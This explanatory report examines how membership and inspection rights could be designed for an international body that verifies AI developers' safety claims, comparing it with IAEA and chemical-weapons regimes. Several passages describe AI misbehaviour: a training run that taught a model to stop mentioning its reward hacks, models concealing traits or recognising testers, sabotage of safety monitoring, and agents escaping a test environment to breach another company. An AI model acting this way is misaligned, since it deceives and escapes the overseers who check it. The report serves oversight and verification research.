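# Membership design of international bodies that verify AI developers' safety claims

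## What the body would check, and whose consent it needs

An international body for verifying AI safety claims, so far only a proposal, would check what developers of advanced artificial intelligence say about the safety of their systems. It could be founded by states, companies or both. The closest comparison is nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what states declare with what its inspectors find. But most of what AI inspectors would want to see belongs to private companies, which keep it secret for commercial and sometimes security reasons. Whether inspectors could see it depends largely on the body's membership design, meaning who may join, what members commit to by joining, and whose law binds the companies.

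Demand for such a body comes from distrust between states. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, observes that countries may decline to regulate their own companies if they cannot see whether rivals are regulating theirs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agreement may be politically feasible only if states can verify it. An ideal scheme would show each side that the other was keeping the rules without exposing either side's important secrets, and most of the difficulty lies in protecting those secrets.

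### Developers and their claims

A frontier AI developer is a company working at or near the leading edge of general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a developer as a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify. Because the state of the art keeps advancing, a body that adopted this definition would have to keep revising its list of companies.

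These developers publish long accounts of their own safety work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, with further sections on safeguards, outside testing and cheating by the model. A safety claim may concern capability (the model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon) or behaviour (it does not deceive its users). Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) makes the behavioural claim that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. Other claims concern how the developer trained the model and which tests it ran on which version.

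Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that the party making it does not fully control. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from evaluation, which measures a system and need not confirm anyone's claim, though a verifier who doubts a test will often want to rerun it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" to cover training, capabilities and the proper conduct of safety tests. Verification depends on what a company claims, so a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives the verifier almost nothing to check. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own claims.

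### Three kinds of evidence

The most obvious thing to ask for is the private model, meaning a model or version of one that the developer has not released and that outsiders can use only with permission. A verifier who can give it tasks can establish that it has an ability, since one clear success is enough. Establishing that it lacks a trait is much harder because, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a model that conceals a trait under test behaves the same as a model without it. They therefore accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a capability is present, but reject them as evidence that deception or hidden objectives are absent. Querying a private model can thus refute a claim of good behaviour but only weakly support one.

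A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal much about its history. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give this as one reason why testing public products is not enough, since a state may want to know whether a model is open to misuse because somebody trained its safeguards away or because the safeguards were never good enough. They add that public testing misses systems used in secret, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and give different answers.

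To check claims about training history, the verifier needs the developer's training logs. These include the data, the computing power used, saved intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints) and the reward settings, which are the rules for scoring the model's attempts so that training can reinforce the high-scoring ones. A single entry can refute a developer's claim that it never trained a model in a certain way, but confirming the claim requires complete logs, which the developer itself writes. Brundage and colleagues expect that even a months-long audit with access to samples of the logs would miss a training run that the company chose not to disclose.

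Evaluation records are the full results of a developer's tests, including unpublished runs and transcripts. A verifier can use them to learn whether the tests took place as described and whether the developer left out failures. The records do not establish that the tests were good. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of evaluation is too young to assess many important properties, even when the records are authentic.

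### Levels of access

A verifier can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, it sends in text and reads the model's replies. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal workings. With white-box access, the verifier has the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, and can observe the activations, the values the network computes as it runs. The verifier may also ask for a version without safety filters, or for permission to train the model further and see how its behavior changes.

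Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the AI systems themselves, and a verifier can have plenty of one and none of the other. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, decision logs, accounts of computing use, staff interviews and casual conversation with employees as sources. They reason that an auditor who does not know who wrote a document, and under what incentives, cannot tell how far to trust it.

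Deeper access to a model helps with some audits more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data found a hidden objective in a model, while a team restricted to queries did not. In their own experiments, they trained small neural networks, or probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how far into the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For measuring unequal treatment of two groups, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies by four open language models, only access to the first hidden layer was crucial, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the probe had not met in training. Access to the internals was decisive in the task closest to an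 inspector's, which was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to something else. The audited models in that task were small classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for frontier systems. The experiments still give a body something to bargain with, since a developer that refuses to open a model's internals might, for some questions, allow many more queries instead.

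Brundage and colleagues combine the two sorts of access into four levels of assurance, with rough costs and dates.

| Level | Access | Time and estimated cost | What an audit could still miss | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one model; company statements about training | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment | Possible already |
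| 2, moderate | Part of the internals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All weights; detailed logs and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
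| 4, very high | The same, with tamper-evident logging and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assume heavy investment soon after the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and intend it for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged that neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible yet, and they expected the fourth to take longer. A body whose members suspect one another of cheating would therefore want a level of assurance that nobody could yet provide. Most outside evaluators at the time had only black-box access, but it is hard to establish exactly how much access companies gave them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*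 (2026) proposes its own scale of access but had to infer current practice from public information, which may not match what companies actually grant.

### The Gemini 4 Argon disclosure

A Google disclosure of 13 October 2026 shows how much a single line in a training log can matter. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of misconduct. Dragan and Popa described a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", solutions that score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

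The figures appear in a passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. During training, hacking vocabulary in the model's reasoning became 61% rarer, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of hacking as a whole, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

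The reward settings would have shown an outside inspector the cause, if the inspector knew to check whether the scoring process could see the reasoning. To find the effect, the inspector would have needed transcripts from early and late in training, with reasoning and solution side by side, and a way to recognise hacks whether or not the model mentioned them. Evaluation records from the end of the run could have shown that silent hacks were common, but not, without the earlier transcripts, that training had made them so. Querying the finished model would not have revealed the problem, because a model that has learned not to mention its shortcuts looks, on a quick reading, like a model that takes few. A written policy would have been misleading, because it would have described what Google meant to do, and the penalty was an accident.

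### What instruments can check

Some researchers hope that instruments could do much of this work without the intrusion. Baker and colleagues divide the job into two parts. The verifier must check that the developer has accurately declared how it used computing power, which covers both how a model was developed and what its test results were. It must also check that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as strong as that check.

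They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could be enough on its own. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The hardware layers could be more precise, but a determined state could probably get round them until much more research and development is done. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with only a few loyal accomplices.

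Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to verify large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. They acknowledge that a developer could break a rule on all of a model's training data using too little computing for their methods to detect. This limit matters in Google's case because the run Google described was small. A brief phase of training that put pressure on a model's reasoning might also go undetected, and then only logs or someone who was there would reveal it.

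Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a compatible view in a different way. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work gives the aim as knowing where AI chips are, what they are doing and what the resulting models can do. To trust a test of a foreign model, they argue, a state must know that it is testing the right model, that the process leaks neither side's secrets and that the test measures something real. Secure areas within a chip, which run only code that both sides have approved, could help with the first two, although existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Most of the methods they survey need years of research. In the meantime, they propose more access. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, and interviews can provide evidence about almost any claim. This approach is technically modest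 but politically difficult, because somebody has to agree to let the inspectors in.

### The chain of consent

The body would first need the developer's consent, because the developer has the files. When the developer acts alone, it sets the terms, and a recent investigation shows what those terms can be. Autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

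A developer's home state is the state whose law binds it because its headquarters, staff or computers are there. That state can compel the developer to give access it would not volunteer, but so far few states have tried. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven laws and policy instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found none under which outside verifiers routinely had the access needed to check all the claims it called for. They concede that their ratings involve judgement, but California's legislative history is consistent with the finding. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to assess safety; SB 53 kept the concern with catastrophic risk but dropped that requirement. A home state can also block access. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a willing company may still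 be unable to open its files to an international inspector.

A treaty ordinarily binds the home state but not the company. To bind the company, the state must pass implementing legislation, national law that turns its promise to other states into an obligation on firms in its territory. The treaty may also provide for managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question within agreed limits. The international body's inspectors have only the rights that its members gave it. If any of these parties withholds consent, a request for access fails unless the design provides a way around the refusal.

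Two early papers on international AI institutions classified them by function, which was sensible when the question was what such an institution might be for. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to develop AI and spread access to it, and a joint project for safety research. Later that year, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed the growing number of proposals and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. But two bodies with the same function can have very different powers to see a training log, depending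 on who belongs to them and on what terms.

### A disputed model in State A

Suppose a developer in State A says that it trained an unreleased model without putting any pressure on the model's written reasoning, and that the model passed its sabotage tests. State B doubts both claims. The international body asks to query the model and to read the training logs and all the evaluation records.

The two claims are connected. If the sabotage tests relied on reading the model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, a pass is much weaker evidence once training has taught the model to leave such signs out. The body therefore needs the logs to interpret the test results, and the unpublished results to learn whether the pass came after several failures. It also needs the model itself, to repeat some of the tests and to confirm that the records belong to this version and not to a better-behaved one. Queries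 alone could hardly vindicate the developer, though they might vindicate State B by catching the model committing sabotage.

The developer may refuse because its reward settings are among its most valuable secrets. State A may have no law requiring the developer to comply, or may have a law that forbids showing the logs to foreigners. The body may also have no right to ask for the logs, if State A never joined or joined on terms that don't cover training logs.

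## Joining an organisation and accepting its inspections

A state can belong to the IAEA without agreeing to any inspections, because it joins by one legal act and admits inspectors by another. Some states have done only one of the two. Somalia became a member in 2024, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia Joins International Atomic Energy Agency*, but its safeguards agreement, the treaty that sets out what inspectors may see, came into force only in 2026. Timor-Leste's agreement came into force in 2024, and the agency's members approved its admission in 2026, making it the 182nd member by the count in Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica e à Convenção sobre Munições* (2026). If an AI body worked in the same way, State B could not infer from State A's membership who could read the training logs.

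### What a member accepts

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, dates from 1956. To join today, a state needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors, the smaller of the two governing bodies, and the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a vote. Under Article IV, both bodies must determine that the applicant is able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership.

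Those obligations are light. A member pays its share of the budget, grants the agency's staff the legal immunities they need and refrains from trying to influence them. It must hand over scientific information that it developed with the agency's help, and it should share any other information that would be useful "in the judgement of the member".

Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency does not by itself commit a state to safeguards, the agency's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to military use. Under the agency's Statute, safeguards apply only to projects that the agency has assisted and to arrangements or activities for which the states concerned have requested them. In those cases, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the material, and the state's escorts may not delay them. A member that has neither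 received assistance nor requested safeguards has no duty under the Statute to admit inspectors. An AI body on the same lines would begin with a right to inspect whatever it had supplied, such as computing power for a research project. It would have no right to inspect a private model that a company had trained on its own chips.

### What the agreements add

Most nuclear inspections are based on another treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the standard agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It declares this material, and inspectors compare the declaration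 with operating records and their own measurements.

The IAEA inspects some states more intensively than others. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material. Routes that would take two years or less, and those that involve the most sensitive materials, get the most attention.

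A "comprehensive" agreement may not apply in full, because a state with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol that suspends much of it. In mid-2025, 13 states still had the original version of this protocol, under which they need not file an initial report on their material and the agency has no right to carry out checks. The agency no longer draws any conclusions about those states. Another 86 states had a revised version, which restores both the reporting requirement and the agency's right to carry out checks.

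Even a full comprehensive agreement can miss undeclared activity. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it declared. The agency responded with a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it declares much more, including some research that uses no nuclear material, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The agency can then work towards what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and that nothing suggests any is undeclared. By June 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech on behalf of the European Union. The protocol is optional, and governments can take years to bring it into force. Algeria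 signed one in 2018 that was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

The AI counterpart of Iraq's secret programme is an undisclosed training run, which inspectors with rights over declared models only could easily miss.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their item-specific agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency let inspectors check only the facilities, material or equipment on an agreed list. These lists often began with imports whose suppliers insisted on inspection.

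The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections by the agency. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, listing civilian facilities from which the agency chooses some to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International notes that inspectors do not have access to all of these states' facilities and that the states can withdraw material from safeguards. The offers began partly as a response to a commercial complaint. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors, and in 1967 the United States offered to open its own civilian plants.

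More states have accepted the IAEA's inspections than have joined the agency. In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. The IAEA's breakdown for 2024 includes three item-specific agreements and five voluntary offers, so the other 183 are comprehensive agreements. The Additional Protocol was in force for 144 states: 138 with comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia have since brought both a safeguards agreement and the protocol into force, so the totals should now be at least 193 agreements and 146 protocols. The agency has 182 members, and the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), dated 24 November, lists 13 other states as non-members.

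### Non-members, India and North Korea

Twelve of the 13 non-members are small or poor states with little nuclear activity, and at least ten of those have comprehensive agreements. The exceptions at the end of 2024 were Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Andorra has also accepted the Additional Protocol. The NPT obliges these states to make an agreement with the agency but not to join it. They accept inspectors from a body in which they have no vote, which is probably a small burden because there is so little to inspect. A state with a large AI industry would accept this less readily, but the precedent shows that an inspector's right of entry need not depend on membership.

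India, by contrast, helped prepare for the agency's opening and has been a member since 1957, but it accepts inspections at only some of its facilities. It stayed out of the NPT, which would have required it to renounce nuclear weapons, and for decades inspectors saw only a few Indian facilities. Under a nuclear deal with the United States in the 2000s, India divided its reactors into civilian and military ones, placed the civilian ones under safeguards and gained access to foreign fuel and technology. But India itself decided which reactors counted as civilian, and its Additional Protocol is much narrower than the model, dealing mainly with exports. Inspectors can confirm that the listed facilities serve civilian purposes, but they do not assess the others and are not expected to.

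The thirteenth non-member is North Korea, which used to be a member. It joined the agency in 1974 and the NPT in 1985, and its comprehensive agreement came into force in 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match its declaration of plutonium and asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, but then suspended the decision. It left the agency in June 1994.

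Under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, a member can leave by written notice, but it must still meet its obligations under agency projects and pay its budget contribution for that year. The Statute has no comparable rule for safeguards agreements that did not arise from such projects, which end according to their own terms. The standard comprehensive safeguards agreement remains in force while the state is a party to the NPT, so the IAEA held that North Korea still had to admit inspectors after it left the agency.

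The agency had the stronger legal argument but gained little access from it. Inspectors stayed to monitor a freeze of certain facilities under a deal between North Korea and the United States, until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and other states have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. The agency still counts the safeguards agreement as in force, which is why it had 191 agreements in mid-2025 but applied safeguards in only 190 states in 2024. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities. A separate agreement can therefore preserve a state's duty to admit inspectors after it leaves the organisation, but cannot force the state to let them in.

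### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also accepts inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This basic duty applies without a further agreement, so a member cannot avoid it by declining to sign one. All members join on the same terms, including the United States and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles.

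Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW can send inspectors to any member state. It carries out regular inspections, including some in the chemical industry, and special ones when it suspects that a state has chemical weapons. One member can also request a challenge inspection of another, which inspectors can launch within 12 hours of notification. The IAEA's voluntary offers include no comparable mechanism, so if the United States leaves a plant off its list, another state cannot get it added by raising suspicions.

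### Whether there is a trade-off

The argument for keeping membership and inspection separate is that states join more readily when joining does not oblige them to open anything to inspectors, and that members who joined on easy terms can be brought to accept inspection later. The argument for combining the two in a single commitment is that the body sees more of each member. If all of this is right, the body's designers must choose between having many members and having good access to them.

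Membership figures suggest that inspection deters few states from joining an international body, but those few tend to be the ones that other states worry about. The Chemical Weapons Convention has more than 190 parties, which is more than the IAEA has members, and nearly all IAEA members have accepted comprehensive safeguards even though membership does not require them. Most states have little to lose by accepting inspection, and roughly a hundred of the 183 comprehensive safeguards agreements come with a small quantities protocol. However, India, Israel and Pakistan would almost certainly not belong to the IAEA if membership required comprehensive safeguards, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since only a few states have frontier AI developers, an AI body could attract 180 members on easy terms and still have no access to any model that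 its members were worried about.

There is even less evidence that easy membership leads states to accept inspections. Somalia and Guinea were members of the International Atomic Energy Agency before their safeguards agreements came into force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged them to conclude those agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan have been members for decades without accepting comprehensive safeguards. India did open more facilities to inspection, but in exchange for nuclear trade.

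Separate commitments are easier to upgrade. The agency could offer the Additional Protocol to willing states without amending its Statute, which would have required a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. This matters for AI because the useful evidence keeps changing. A treaty drafted before models wrote out their reasoning would probably not have listed the reward settings at issue in Google's Gemini disclosure, but an optional protocol could add them for the states that agreed. The drawback is that reluctant states can wait. In mid-2025, 28 years after the model protocol appeared, 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought an additional protocol into force.

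A single commitment does give more access per member, at least on paper, but that access may go unused. No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. Wasil recounts that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the convention, but that stricter enforcement stalled in the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. These cases show that an equal duty on paper may constrain a great power less than other members. They mostly concern enforcement, though, and do not show that the OPCW would have had better access to either state under separate agreements. Negotiators who know that everyone must accept the same text may also write only what the most reluctant important state can tolerate.

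The trade-off therefore exists only for a handful of states, and the total number of members is a poor guide to which design is better. If the home states of the leading developers would join a treaty with inspection built in, there is little reason to let them join without it. A rule like one in the IAEA Statute might help persuade them. The Statute came into force only once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI treaty could go further and bind nobody until both State A and State B had ratified it, so that neither would have to open its developers' files while the other stayed outside.

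### Joining on the nuclear-weapon states' terms

If joining the body and accepting its inspections are separate commitments, the leading AI states may well ask for the terms the nuclear-weapon states got, which were membership, influence and the right to choose which of their facilities are open to inspection. Those terms made some sense for nuclear weapons, because the NPT's inspections exist to stop more countries from getting the bomb and the nuclear-weapon states were already known to have it. An AI body, however, would exist largely to check the most advanced developers. If their home states had voluntary-offer agreements and all other states had comprehensive ones, inspectors would have less power over those developers than over less advanced ones elsewhere.

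The obvious weakness is that the state chooses which models to offer for inspection. A government that expected one model to pass and had doubts about another would offer only the first, and a clean result would be no evidence about the second. The state's ability to withdraw a model may be worse. Suppose a developer's model improved during further training until it could give serious help with a cyberattack. State B would most want an inspection at that point, but State A could take the model off the list without breaking any rule.

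Selective access might still be enough to check some AI safety claims. Nuclear inspectors need an account of all of a state's material before they can say that none is missing, but many AI safety claims concern a single model and might be checked using that model's own records. Selective access would also let inspectors develop their methods and show companies worried about their secrets that they can keep them. (The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and an AI body would need at least as strict a rule.) Great powers have also accepted inspection when they could inspect the other side in return. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, separately from the IAEA. Rivalry makes leading AI states secretive, but it also gives them a reason to want to inspect each other.

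None of this removes the objection, because the model in dispute is the one a state would leave out. The terms would have to change. State A could keep the right to exclude military systems but give the body a complete list of its developers' other models, from which the inspectors would choose. It could also give up the right to withdraw a model once another member had questioned a claim about it. That would be much more than any nuclear-weapon state has conceded in its voluntary offer, so the objection is probably right about what leading states would offer first, though negotiations could end with stronger terms.

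### The "IAEA for AI" debate

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have suggested the IAEA as a model. Advocates want a body that would set safety standards and inspect compliance, and some also want it to track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil sympathises with the aim and thinks the agency's inspectors have given governments valuable evidence, but points out that the agency cannot punish anyone. It can report a state to the Security Council, but any further action depends on the great powers. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which weakened it badly. Wasil concludes that an AI agreement would need continuing support from national governments. Consent to inspection needs continuing support too, because a government may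 later regret giving it.

Many critics reject the analogy between the IAEA and an international AI body. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, observes that they usually do so at the level of the whole organisation, citing differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of states. Krawec takes no position on whether to build an IAEA for AI, but examines whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme has an equivalent for AI. The IAEA compares what the state reports, what inspectors collect and information from other sources, such as news reports or other governments. An AI body could similarly compare a developer's logs, the results of the body's own tests and outside evidence about the developer's data centres.

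Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. Krawec rates a database of public information about AI development as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill. An inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must file, is rated low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. In these three cases, tools that need more consent are less feasible. This makes it difficult to assemble an inspectorate from the easy tools, because the public database would contain no private training logs. Even the hardware inventory would list the chips without revealing what ran on them.

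Krawec's study leaves out the different types of safeguards agreement, but these determine which tools inspectors may use in a given state. The usual objection to the analogy, that software is nothing like uranium, does not apply here, because a government can refuse to open a laboratory for much the same reasons as it refuses to open a reactor. A body that lets members join without opening any facilities to inspection will face such refusals whatever it inspects.

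### The request in State A

State B doubts that State A's developer kept all pressure off the model's written reasoning, and doubts the sabotage tests too. The terms State A has accepted determine what the body can see.

| State A's position | Access to the disputed model, its training logs and evaluation records |
|---|---|
| Member, no inspection agreement | None, unless State A invites the inspectors |
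| Item-specific agreement | Yes, if the agreement lists this model |
| Voluntary offer | Yes, while State A keeps the model on its list |
| Comprehensive agreement | Yes, for every model and training run that State A must declare |
| Comprehensive agreement with an additional protocol | The same, plus visits to look for undeclared runs and tests |
| Party to a single treaty with inspection built in | Yes, as far as the treaty's common rules extend |
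| Outside that treaty, with no other agreement | None |

The outcome in every row depends on State A's consent, but State A gives that consent at different times. Under a voluntary offer, it decides when it already knows which model is under suspicion and perhaps what the logs contain. Under a comprehensive agreement or a single treaty, it decided years earlier, when it could not know whether it would be the accuser or the accused. That uncertainty gives a state more reason to agree to fair rules, which seems the best argument for settling the duty to accept inspections in advance, whether in one treaty or two.

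State A could still leave. If its only commitment was to a single treaty, its duty to admit inspectors would end when its withdrawal took effect, unless the treaty provided for inspections already under way. A separate agreement could outlast its membership and give State B a stronger complaint, but that may not secure compliance. North Korea's neighbours have had such a complaint for thirty years. Even if State A stays and complies, the right to see the training logs can be claimed only against State A, because the developer that holds them has not signed any agreement.

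## How a treaty between states reaches a private company

If a state has promised by treaty to give inspectors access to training logs and one of its developers refuses to open them, the state has broken the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it cannot use a gap in its own law as an excuse. But the developer may have done nothing illegal unless the state has passed implementing legislation that its regulators and courts can enforce.

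Some countries treat a treaty as domestic law once they ratify it, but even there a promise of access does not specify which manager must open which file, or what happens to one who refuses. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is enforceable as domestic law only if its own terms give it that effect or Congress has passed a statute to implement it.

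### A duty to legislate

The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires its members to pass this legislation. Article VII (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty prohibits states from doing. Each member must make violations a crime, including when its own nationals commit them abroad. It must also have a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Article VI requires members to give inspectors access to industrial facilities.

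National laws fill in the details. Australia's act, in the version published by the Australian Government (2014), provides for permits and search warrants, sets rules for managed access, and creates offences such as interfering with monitoring equipment or making false statements. Britain's National Authority is part of the energy ministry and handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

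Many states have been slow to pass laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. By July 2025, 28 years after it came into force, 166 of its 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation, and 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). These figures rely on the states' own reports, and only nine of the 27 states that had reported no law answered that year's questionnaire. Even willing governments need time. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, passed its implementing act 18 months later and received its first routine inspections of chemical plants in 2000. An AI developer may train and retire several generations of models in three years.

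An AI treaty could avoid the delay by taking effect for a state only once that state's law was in place. The law would also need to be specific. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction under the chemical weapons act for spreading chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox, because it did not believe Congress had meant the act to cover a local assault. A court might read a vague duty to "cooperate with AI inspectors" just as narrowly, so the AI law should name training logs, reward settings and unpublished test results.

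Some developers will have their staff in one country and their computers in another. Under the chemical convention, when one member has a facility on another's territory, the first member has the duties of the inspected state and the host must help the inspectors. If the host is not a party to the convention, the inspected state must do all it can to get inspectors in, and must show that it did so if it fails. An AI treaty with this rule would give developers a reason to rent computers in a non-member state. Requiring developers to keep a full copy of their logs in their home country would remove much of the advantage.

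### A routine chemical inspection

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large quantities, and Schedule 3 contains ones that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

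| Type of facility | Annual amount that opens it to inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams | 24 hours | As long as required | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
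| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The process starts when a company reports its production to the National Authority, which sends the OPCW a national declaration naming each plant, its owner, location and main activities. For scheduled chemicals, the state must declare past production and plans for the coming year, and it must declare any extra Schedule 3 activity at least five days before that activity begins. The state gives Schedule 3 quantities as broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so that the declaration reveals little about the business. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to give notice of a large training run before it starts and to state its computing power within a range.

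The OPCW's staff, rather than the state, choose which sites to inspect. They select Schedule 2 plants according to risk and make the timing hard to predict. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, they use weighted random selection, and no state can receive more than 20 of these inspections a year. For most states the limit is lower, at three plus 5% of the number of declared sites, so a state with 100 sites can receive at most eight. A national limit suits an industry that is spread around the world, but in AI it would shield the two countries with the most to inspect, where most of the leading developers are based.

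The OPCW then notifies the National Authority, which tells the company. According to Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*, Singapore's officials also visit the plant in advance to help the operator prepare. Five days is little time to remove all traces of a chemical from a plant, but an AI developer could edit a log in minutes. An AI treaty would therefore need to require developers to preserve their records at all times. Developers could also give the verification body digital fingerprints of their logs during training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them.

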